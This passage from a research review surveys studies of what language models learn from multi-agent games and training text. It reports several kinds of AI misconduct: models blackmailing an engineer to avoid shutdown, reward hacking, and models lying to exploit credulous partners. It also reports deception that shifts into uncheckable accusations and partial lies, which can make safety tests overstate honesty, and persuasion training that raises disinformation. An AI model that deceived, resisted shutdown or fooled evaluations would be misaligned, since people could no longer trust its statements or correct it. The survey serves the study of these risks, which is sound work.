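These experiments provide little evidence about deception because few of them let agents send signals. In both norm experiments, the environment coloured agents automatically, so an offender could not claim to be innocent. Agents that can communicate do not necessarily learn to lie. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had pairs of agents divide a set of items and gave them a channel for messages with no fixed meaning. Agents trained on their joint reward learned to use the channel, but selfish agents did not use it effectively.

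This is probably because a receiver learns to ignore messages that are unreliable from the start, so the sender gains nothing by choosing them carefully, whether to inform or to mislead. In Floreano's robots, by contrast, the signal was useful before it became misleading.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) found that agents with partly conflicting rewards can learn to communicate using standard algorithms, and that they communicate more as their interests overlap more. The paper distinguishes this from manipulation, in which the sender influences the receiver only for its own benefit. Deception therefore seems most likely where agents share enough interests to trust each other's signals but can still gain from abusing that trust. The finding fits the model in which cooperation creates opportunities for deceivers, but a demonstration that trained agents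 lie and keep lying in new settings would be much stronger evidence.

### Whether the behaviour transferred

The main limit of these studies is that designers fixed the rewards, and the agents usually acted in the world where they had learned. An agent that attacks when apples are scarce, or cleans a river because its utility function includes the others' rewards, may just be doing what earns reward. Leibo and colleagues paired agents from peaceful and aggressive worlds to calculate the game's payoffs, but did not test whether either kind would keep its habits. Vinitsky's team took its games from Melting Pot, a collection designed to test agents with unfamiliar partners, but the team's main results came from the groups in which the agents had trained.

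Three of the studies ran some form of transfer test. Baker's agents continued to reciprocate with partners that followed fixed rules after the shared rewards and the uncertainty were removed. But this purely selfish game was not entirely new to them, because it was at the edge of the range of games they trained on. Reciprocity could also increase an agent's own reward in that game, so it is a strategy that generalises well rather than clear evidence of a value.

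The silly-rules study placed one agent at a time in an otherwise empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps, with learning switched off. Agents from populations with a taboo avoided the poisonous berry although nobody was there to punish them, and those trained with the silly rule also avoided the harmless one. Agents trained with the silly rule also shot a marked agent sooner than those trained with only the important rule. The harmless berry is the more telling case because avoiding it had never protected anyone from poison. However, the agents could not learn that the room was safe, and they may not have registered that the others were absent.

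In the 2025 study, the choice between a red and a blue agent also took place in a separate room with learning switched off. It revealed a preference that the reward had never favoured, which the other two tests could not do. This was also the only one of the three behaviours that the researchers tracked while further experience worked against it, and the preference gradually disappeared.

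## Language models trained in games with other models

The agents that gathered apples and berries started out acting at random, and few of them could send messages. A language model starts a game already trained on human text, so it can make promises and accusations from the first round, and it often cooperates before any training on the game. That training can strengthen, weaken or redirect these habits. The four studies below trained models that are small by 2026 standards, changing each model's parameters according to how well it did among other models. Chassang's farms revised only their written constitutions, while the model behind them stayed the same.

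### Learning from the result of a game

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token partly at random, so it can play the same game in many ways. In reinforcement learning, the model plays repeatedly, and the program running the game computes a reward at the end of each game. Training then makes the tokens from games with higher rewards than usual more likely, and those from games with lower rewards less likely.

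The procedure needs to know what "usual" means. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which three of the four studies used in some form, finds out by repetition. The model plays several times from the same starting position, and each game gets a score called the advantage:

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Suppose a model plays one deal eight times and gets a reward R of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If it wins twice, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each win has an advantage of +1.73 and each loss −0.58. If it wins six times, each win has an advantage of only +0.58 and each loss −1.73. Surprising results therefore change the model most. If it wins or loses all eight games, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those games. Most versions of this method also penalise the model for moving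 too far from its starting point, which helps keep its language intelligible.

In the simplest version, everything the model wrote in a game gets the same score. A winning game may contain a sharp inference, a lie and an idle remark, and training makes all three more likely. Over many games, behavior that helps the model win should appear more often in the wins, but training can also reinforce useless habits, and it doesn't distinguish between honesty and deceit when both help the model win.

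### Own payoff, joint payoff and reciprocity

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on three two-player social dilemmas. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions relabelled A and B so that the models would not recognise it. In each round of another, called Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins, and each privately holds a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends the other a message, then both state how many coins they want. If the requests exceed ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players then see the hands and the requests.

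If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other can collect 100 points. If both ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. By being greedy, the player with the losing hand therefore gains 5 points, and its partner loses 50. Each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so each averages 50 points per round if both always cooperate and 27.5 if both are always greedy.

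The researchers first used self-play to train models from three families, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and rewarded each player for its own points. All of the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became less cooperative as they trained. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other truthfully which hand they held and then asked for every coin. Lying would probably have gained them nothing, since the partner would ask for everything anyway.

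Rewarding each player for the sum of both players' points produced almost perfect cooperation, but these agents kept giving to partners that took everything.

The third method, Advantage Alignment, comes from research on agents that take account of how their own actions affect what a partner learns. An early method modelled the partner's learning explicitly, but the computation it needed grew with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment assumes only that the partner tends to choose actions that bring it more reward. From this it derives a correction to the score of each round t:

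A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, β sets the strength of the correction, and γ makes older rounds count less. The sum measures how well player 1 has done recently. Player 1 gets credit for helping its partner if the sum is positive, and for hurting its partner if the sum is negative.

In the donation game, the giver loses 1 point and the partner gains 3. With β = 1 and no discounting, giving scores −1 + 3 × 1 = 2 for a player whose recent record is +1, so training makes it more likely. For a player whose record is −1, giving scores −1 + 3 × (−1) = −4, so training makes it less likely. Since players do badly mainly when their partners exploit them, they learn something close to tit-for-tat. The method requires the partner's rewards during training, but the finished agent doesn't.

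The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents built from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, over eight training runs.

| First player trained with | Second player trained with | First player's points | Second player's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint payoff | Joint payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint payoff | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
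| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Unconditional cooperation is fragile because greed doesn't hurt the greedy player. A greedy agent paired with an unconditional cooperator earns 50.6 points, slightly more than the 49.9 that cooperators earn with each other, and cuts its partner's income to about a third of the usual amount. A greedy agent paired with an Advantage Alignment agent earns 30.0, while two Advantage Alignment agents earn 41.6 each. On these averages, Advantage Alignment agents would out-earn greedy ones once they made up about 10 percent of a mixed population. Below that share, they would do slightly worse, as the first tit-for-tat players do among keepers.

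Advantage Alignment agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to their 37.1. In the third game, where players divide hats, books and balls without talking, the gap was wider, at 134 to 103. The agents' cooperation looks like a strategy, since an agent that valued cooperation for its own sake would have no reason to take more from a partner just because that partner never retaliates.

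Piche and colleagues then trained a new agent to maximize its own payoff against opponents that did not learn. One was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which they set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit the larger model, partly by lying about the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that the opponent should therefore ask for less, and the opponent agreed. In a single run, it also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no way to profit from greed and learned to cooperate.

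The same reward thus produced greedy but honest behavior in self-play and lying against a credulous partner. This fits the earlier finding that deception benefits the speaker only when listeners act on what they hear. Training against a trusting model that seems harmless can therefore teach a learner to lie.

Advantage Alignment did not always work. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split became greedy, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo, ended in malformed output. But without the Advantage Alignment correction, every run became greedy, even when the agents also trained against a pool of their own earlier versions.

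### Coordination and deception in hidden-role games

The players in these dilemmas knew who their partner was and saw what it had done. In hidden-role games, the majority has to find a few opponents who pretend to be on its side. In Werewolves, for instance, two werewolves hide among four villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, and one villager, the Seer, picks a player and learns whether that player is a werewolf. Each day everyone speaks, then votes to execute somebody.

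*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models on Werewolves and two similar games and kept three others for testing. The main model, with 4 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the winning side's turns in 292 games played by stronger models. It then trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO), with a reward based only on wins and losses and a penalty for responses the program could not read. Each update used 36 deals, each played eight times. The learner played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, played the other side.

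After 180 updates, the model's win rate had risen from 57 to 81 percent in the games it trained on and from 40 to 54 percent in the three new ones. The gain in the new games is less certain, because ten further runs with about half as many games per update averaged 46 percent in those games, and a full repeat of the main run had fallen to 38 percent by the same point.

The number of players that were learning also mattered. When the learner controlled its whole team, it did just as well in the training games but won only about 47 percent of the new ones. In self-play, where it controlled both teams, training collapsed after about 90 updates, as the model's responses ran on until they hit the length limit.

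The two sides learned different kinds of skill. The next table pools all six games and adds Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent the model had never played against.

| Side and opponent | Win rate after imitation | Win rate after 180 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against the new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against the new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

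The majority gained about as much against the new opponent as against the familiar one, but the hidden side's large gain disappeared against the new one. The majority wins by pooling what its members know, which should work whoever the werewolves are. A hidden player has to say things that a particular audience will believe, and He and colleagues suggest that the model fitted its deception to Gemma. This is a reasonable guess, but one new opponent is too few to establish a general rule.

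After reinforcement learning, the villagers, who are the majority, shared more information and voted together more often. Seers announced what they had learned in 63 percent of their speeches, up from 35 percent, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64 percent of rounds, up from 35 percent. In 37 of 60 test games of Werewolves, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those games. Before reinforcement learning, they voted this way on the first day in 15 games.

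Some of this coordination was crude. The share of the model's speeches that nearly copied an earlier one rose from 19 to 43 percent. In one game, the Seer voiced suspicion of two players for "pushing for Shirley to be targeted", and the other villagers, including Shirley, repeated this word for word. They were right about the werewolf, but a group that repeats whatever its first speaker claims would be easy to mislead.

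Training changed how the model deceived when it played on the hidden side. He and colleagues had another language model label every speech. They also tested the trained model outside the games with AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. For example, a simulated customer might ask about a product that the assistant knows has a faulty zipper. The first two rows below are shares of the hidden side's speeches, and the last three are shares of 290 dialogues.

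| | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Outright falsification outside the games | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| Partial lie outside the games | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| Truthful outside the games | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |

A false statement of fact is risky in these games because a vote, a death or another player's knowledge can expose it. An accusation is safer. If a werewolf calls an innocent villager's behaviour suspicious, nothing in the game record can prove that the werewolf does not suspect the villager. Both moves are deception, since they lead others to a false belief and continue because they benefit the player who makes them. Training shifted the model from false statements of fact to accusations like this,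 which other players can't check.

The dialogues outside the games show the same shift. The model denied the fault less often and more often concealed it or gave an evasive answer. The share of truthful dialogues was about the same after 240 updates as after imitation, so the customer was no more likely to learn the truth. But a safety test that counted only false statements would show a drop of about a third, which evaluators could mistake for growing honesty.

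The figures for 240 updates come from a model that had trained too long. Its win rate in the new games had dropped from 54 to 45 percent, and in one of them it said "I need to eat some cheese" before guessing a secret word wrongly. The shift was smaller but already visible at 180 updates. The speech labels and the dialogues also come from a single training run. The ten further runs confirmed only results that a simple program can count, such as votes and copied speeches.

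Language models also played the customer and judged the dialogues. The researchers checked 40 of the speech labels by hand and agreed with all 16 that concerned framing or white lies, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. They did not report a comparison model trained only on the majority side, so it is unclear whether practice at hiding caused the change outside the games or whether any long training on these games would have made the model more evasive.

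### What win-or-lose rewards fail to teach

Rewarding wins does not always even teach a model to play well. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player in six hidden-role games where the other players were fixed models. The reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Most results were flat or erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 at one point but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, where a good team tries to complete missions despite hidden traitors, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39.

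A win depends on the learner's inferences, speeches and votes, but also on luck and the other players' mistakes, so the result is often a poor guide to whether the learner played well. Win-or-lose rewards do seem to teach well when one decision settles the game, as it can for the Assassin in Avalon. If the traitors fail to stop the missions, their Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, the good player who secretly knows who the traitors are. When the learner always played the Assassin, its results improved steadily. It also said less and less during the discussions, apparently because only its final guess mattered.

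He and colleagues got much better results from the same kind of reward. Their model had first imitated winning players and always trained beside copies of itself, which may have given it a better starting point. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered.

Zhang and colleagues next rewarded two component skills directly. To train social reading, they had the agent state its beliefs about the other players' hidden roles and compared them with the actual roles. In Avalon, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from about 55 to 78 percent. To train social influence, they measured whether the other players' votes moved in the direction the agent intended. In one task, the other players voted on a proposed team, heard the agent's message and voted again. Across five models, the second vote matched what the agent wanted 11 to 21 percentage points more often by the end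 of training.

A combined reward worked best. A learner that controlled all the good players in nine-player Werewolf raised its win rate from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent. It then won 72 to 96 percent of games against nine different models playing the werewolves. As in the other study, skill at playing the good side carried over to new opponents.

The influence reward can also teach models to frame innocent players. In another task, the learner played the werewolf's helper and was rewarded for turning the other players' votes away from the werewolf and towards an innocent player of its choice. By the end of training, one DeepSeek model hit its chosen target 29 percentage points more often, while a small Qwen model improved by only 2 points. Because the task rewarded framing directly, the result is little evidence of whether models would frame others unprompted. Zhang and colleagues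 warn that rewarding influence alone can produce agents that persuade effectively for bad ends, since true and false arguments receive the same reward if they change the same votes. Some of the evidence is also incomplete, as the paper describes one of its learning curves as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

### Competition for an audience

Hidden-role games require some players to deceive. Advertisers and politicians can succeed honestly, at least in principle, so competition between them is a better test of whether models deceive without being asked to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source.

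For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each read both and chose one. The model then trained to imitate the version most of them chose. This is simpler than GRPO because it discards the losing version instead of making the model less likely to produce it. In a second variant, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then tested the models on material not used in training and had GPT-4o, a stronger model, flag harmful content.

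The trained models won more often. With text feedback, the audience preferred their texts to the untrained model's in 50.5 to 57.5 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would be a tie. The table shows the share of texts the judge flagged before and after this training.

| Content flagged | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
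| Disinformation in campaign speeches | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign speeches | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten figures rose. The paper's summary gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. Its 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, for example, is about three extra pitches in a thousand. The 189 percent rise in social media disinformation is about 31 extra posts in a thousand, but it occurred only in Qwen. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, although the audience liked them better. The summary also pairs some gains in sales and votes with harms from a different model or training method.

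Success and deception were only loosely connected. Qwen's sales pitches barely became more popular, winning 50.5 percent of comparisons, yet the judge flagged more of them as deceptive. El and Zou didn't train a comparison model on randomly chosen texts, so some of the increase may come from retraining a model on its own writing rather than from competition.

The judge's definitions are crude as well. It counted a text as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. This definition caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would miss an invented quotation. The judge counted phrases such as "fight for the people" as populism, which a voter might dislike without being deceived. People checked 20 of the judge's decisions in each category and mostly agreed with them. Agreement was lowest for unsafe encouragement.

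The models' learned behavior depended partly on the simulated audience. In the original experiment, audience members had short biographies, and some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign speeches did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

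Real people shared some of the simulated audience's preferences. In a survey, they chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 56 percent of 925 choices. These choices involved only 38 people and 49 products, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent judgements would be. The survey covered only sales. Participants never received the products, so they could not discover that a description was false. Real customers can return goods and complain, which might make honesty more profitable than it was in the simulation.

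### Which changes outlast the game

The four studies show how far a model's habits carried over to new settings without further training. None of them kept training a model under new incentives to see how long its habits lasted.

The majority's coordination carried over to new opponents and, less reliably, to new hidden-role games. But sharing information and voting together still wins in those games, so this is better play. The improvement was also fairly narrow. When He and colleagues entered their models in a tournament of 17 competitive games, the gains came from hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, from bargaining. Results in bluffing games and simple payoff-table games did not clearly change.

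The reciprocity that Advantage Alignment taught is also a better strategy for the game, since the agents exploited partners that could not defend themselves. The greedy agents are harder to classify. They kept asking for nearly everything from Advantage Alignment partners, although cooperation would have earned them more. That looks like a habit that persisted after it stopped being useful, but these agents had trained only against greedy copies of themselves and could no longer learn.

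The models exaggerated their pitches even for products they had never seen and without any audience feedback. The exaggeration therefore continued without the reward, but the task was still the one they had trained on. El and Zou did not check whether the models also became less truthful when they had nothing to sell. This would be worth testing, because other experiments have found that training on a narrow task can lead to misbehaviour on unrelated ones.

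The shift from falsification to partial lies was the only change that appeared in a different kind of task, with no voting and no game to win, so it is the best candidate for a change that persists outside the game. However, the assistant in those dialogues still had a reason to hide bad news, so they show how the model deceives when it has a motive, not whether training made it want to deceive. The share of truthful dialogues gives no clear sign that it did.

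## What language models learn about others from text and later training stages

The models that learned to be greedy, cooperative or evasive in games had all been trained beforehand on a great deal of text about people, and none of those experiments varied that text. Two studies from October 2026 examine this earlier training. One changes how the training text describes people, and the other follows models through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

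### Four versions of the same society

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) started from 1,625 scenarios based on public reports of how people use AI assistants. Another language model turned these into news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents. It wrote each document in four versions, which described the same task and setting but gave AI users different motives. For example, researchers who ask an assistant to review the literature might have one of these aims:

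- to make findings accessible to the public (prosocial)
- to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders (antisocial)
- to build expertise and advance their own careers (self-advancing)
- to finish the review (task completion)

Kumar and colleagues then trained three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on each version of the document set, which had about 12,000 documents. The models came to believe what they had read about users. Their estimates of users' motives still differed between versions even when a message told them that they had trained on false information. Antisocial documents also made the models rate the world in general as less good and less safe.

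The models then played the same kind of trust game as the Brazilian fishermen and could send up to ten dollars. In some versions a random device, not the other player, decided how much to return. The table shows the average number of dollars the models sent after seeing a record of ten earlier exchanges.

| Who decides the return, and the record | Original model | Prosocial | Antisocial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
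| Person, generous record | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| AI user, generous record | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Random device, generous record | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Person, exploitative record | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative record | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.19 |

The antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record but $7.19 to a device with the same record. They therefore trusted people less than devices, and AI users least of all. Maximizing earnings can't explain this difference, since a device that returns little is as bad an investment as a person who does.

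The amounts are less reliable than the contrasts. The original model sent about $1.50 to a person with no record, less than it sent to a known exploiter. The prosocial models sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.30 after ten, even though ten are stronger evidence of exploitation. When there was no record, the antisocial models sent more than the original model, although their stated trust in people was lower.

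Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The results on beliefs replicated completely, and prosocial copies again sent more to an unfamiliar person than antisocial ones did ($3.40 versus $1.10). Two other results did not replicate. Antisocial OLMo expected slightly more money back than prosocial OLMo. It also sent less than prosocial OLMo to the exploitative device, which reverses the last row of the table.

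### One antisocial agent at the lake

The trained models also managed a shared fishery. Five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and each aims to maximise its own long-term income. Every month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone caught and talk about it. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills completely. The table shows how many groups still had fish after twelve months.

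| Members of the group | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

With both models, a single antisocial agent caused every group to end early. With Qwen, the agent caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month while its companions caught 10 each, and the lake lasted 3.7 months on average. In every run, the agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. In the months after it had stated a promise, it broke that promise 82 percent of the time.

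In one run, an antisocial agent called Luke took 30 tons, agreed to a limit of 10, and then planned to take 12 because the excess "can be easily explained away". It later told the others that its overfishing was unintentional. The lake collapsed in the fourth month. If Luke caught what it planned, it ended with about 69 tons. Taking 10 tons a month for a year would have given it 120, so its lies did not serve the goal it had been given.

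The prosocial results are much weaker. All-prosocial Qwen groups did worse than groups of the original model, and all-prosocial OLMo groups always collapsed. Training on the documents lowered some general test scores and caused formatting errors, so some groups may have failed because the models had become less capable. OLMo's 7 of 15 is also hard to interpret, because the original OLMo kept the lake from collapsing in only 3 of 5 runs.

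### Expecting exploitation or imitating it

The documents described people who use AI, but surprisingly they also changed how the model itself behaved. One explanation is that a model that expects others to exploit it takes what it can first. But distrust alone doesn't explain why the antisocial agents planned lies, or why they scored far higher than the original model on questionnaires for manipulativeness and callousness. They read bad intent into 78 percent of harmless requests, yet were more willing than the original model to help with malicious ones. The model seems to have adopted the motives it read about as well as expecting them in others. The fishery may have encouraged this, since the model could easily play an agent named Luke as one of the people in the documents.

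Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. A new set of antisocial texts that left out descriptions of how AI assistants behave had much the same effect on beliefs and on the fishery. Documents about misbehaving AI systems did not have this effect. An agent trained on them hardly ever planned to deceive, and 5 of its 15 mixed groups lasted the year. Gloomy texts about misfortunes that were nobody's fault did not make models suspicious of users. None of these controls distinguishes expecting exploitation from imitating it.

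A small amount of antisocial text was enough to change models' beliefs. When antisocial documents made up 1 percent of the training text and ordinary web pages the rest, models endorsed the antisocial account of users 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on web pages alone. That 1 percent was about 130 different documents, each shown roughly three times. At this dose, the two antisocial sets changed beliefs equally but affected behaviour differently. Models trained on one set sent 4.38 dollars to a stranger, and models trained on the other sent 5.41. The documents also came near the end of training, and the same 130 scattered through a model's entire initial training might have no visible effect.

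No reward favoured exploitation in this experiment, so the models did not learn it as a way to earn reward. It appeared in games that the documents never mentioned. In Qwen, it also persisted through 100 steps of reinforcement learning on tool use, which the researchers added to reduce the formatting errors. These results bring it close to a value as defined here, but nobody tested whether further training among trustworthy partners would remove it.

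### Longer records and less cooperation

In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared models at successive stages of training, without altering the training texts. They tested three saved versions from each of seven families of small open models, with up to about 8 billion parameters: after the first training on text, after imitation of demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas, including a three-player donation game and a public goods game. At each decision, the copies had access to either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

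*The Memory Curse* (2026) had earlier found that models cooperated much more when they could see two past rounds than when they saw none, because they could respond to what their partners did. Cooperation fell again with longer records, because a retaliation stayed in view for many rounds and an early accident could lead to repeated retaliation. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness. A short memory works as a crude form of forgiveness because old retaliations drop out of view.

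Liu and colleagues found that post-training makes this effect larger. The middle two columns of the table show averages across six of the games, and the last column shows results for the donation game with 40 rounds visible.

| Stage of training | Change when 40 rounds are visible instead of 2 | Families in which cooperation fell | Giving in the donation game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training on text | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 | 54% |
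| After demonstrations | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 | 14% |
| After preferences or rewards | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 | 10% |

Most of the change came with the demonstrations. The drop at the last stage was small and could be due to chance. A longer series of versions from one family suggests that the decline isn't simply a general loss of cooperativeness. Late in that series, a round of training on following instructions raised cooperation in every setting, but a longer record still reduced cooperation more than it did before post-training.

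In one-off public goods games, the models from the last training stage contributed about 9 percentage points more than those trained only on demonstrations. This difference disappeared in repeated play, so tests of single decisions alone would have led to a different conclusion.

### Better players or quicker to retaliate

The least worrying explanation is that post-training makes models better at doing what the prompt asks. The prompts told each player to maximise its long-run points, and keeping is the tempting move in any single round. Before post-training, models gave about 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance, whether the benefit was barely larger than the cost or more than twice as large. Models that don't respond to payoffs may not respond to history either, so part of the effect Liu and colleagues measured could be models starting to respond to the information in the prompt.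 However, two of the seven families already responded to longer records before post-training, with giving falling by about 6 and 8 percentage points.

But a player that was good at maximizing its long-run points should often have cooperated. The prompts gave a 99 percent chance of another round. If the others stop giving when one player stops, cooperation in this donation game could survive with a chance of 91 percent or less, depending on the payoffs tested. The post-trained groups also earned fewer points in the donation and public goods games, the two where the rate of cooperation determines average earnings. This does not completely rule out skilled play, since competent selfish players can also get stuck in a pattern where nobody cooperates.

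The results of a further test are harder to explain by skill. The researchers told models that the current round of a public goods game was the last, so keeping their resources was a better choice than contributing, whatever had happened before. Models contributed about 35 percent of the time when they saw the record of past play and roughly half the time when it was hidden. A model that only maximised its own payoff would never have contributed. These models seem to have been willing to contribute but to have held back after reading how others had behaved, as many people do in such games. However, the model families differed so much that the average is only rough evidence.

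Results from the common-pool game better support the skill explanation. Telling models that the game would continue, instead of ending after this round, raised restraint by 6 points before post-training, 14 points after training on demonstrations and 25 points at the last stage. Post-training apparently made models more responsive to future rounds in one game and less forgiving in several others. The comparison cannot show which demonstrations or rewards were responsible, because each model family was trained differently.

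### Narrow training with wide effects

Training on assistant work changed how these models treated one another in games. Other experiments have found that much narrower training can affect an even wider range of behavior. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect in models that had learned to reward hack, which means exploiting loopholes in how their work is scored.

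A possible reason is that a language model has learned to imitate many characters, and later training selects among them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this the persona selection model and is unsure how complete an explanation it is. On this view, a model that repeatedly writes sabotaged code becomes more like a character who would do that, and such a character also lies. The antisocial fishing agents would fit this account, but when Kumar and colleagues shifted the model's internal activity along directions associated with such characters, the amounts it sent hardly changed.

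What a model has read can also determine which values it learns from later training. In an experiment by Anthropic, two models read documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One model's documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other's to supporting America. Both models then trained on identical examples of those preferences, and each generalised to the value given in its own documents. Two agents could therefore learn different values from the same multi-agent training because they had read different things beforehand.

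### Which good habits carried over

Good conduct might spread just as bad conduct can. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads in company emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over three such tests.

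Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Yet training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike the training dilemmas.

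A different data set, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, did as well with about a tenth of the text. The model trained on it also scored best overall in the broader audit. The results depended on the quality of the reasoning. Claude had rewritten each answer to match its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

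Training on documents also helped, as Kumar's results would suggest. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave admirably. Few of these documents resembled the tests, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the improvement would survive training that rewards ruthlessness.

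Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to that test in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They devoted 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning to conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. This model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and significantly worse on 3, compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. Another model, for which these conversations covered only health, still improved on 17 evaluations in other areas, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code.

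The researchers then trained the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. It still scored better on alignment tests than a comparison model given the same harmful training. Brennan and colleagues' model of socialisation predicts this pattern, in which earlier learning slows later corruption, but the researchers have not yet isolated the cause.

### How far the effects reach

Other reports are less encouraging. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character frequently affect only a narrow range of situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models from that year sabotaging code and assisting fraud in tests where they acted on their own.

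These reports are compatible with researchers' success at reducing failures they can measure, because a fix can work well beyond its training examples and still fail in many of the situations a model will meet. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also helped in longer conversations and on a benchmark the agents had not used. But Anthropic notes that nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

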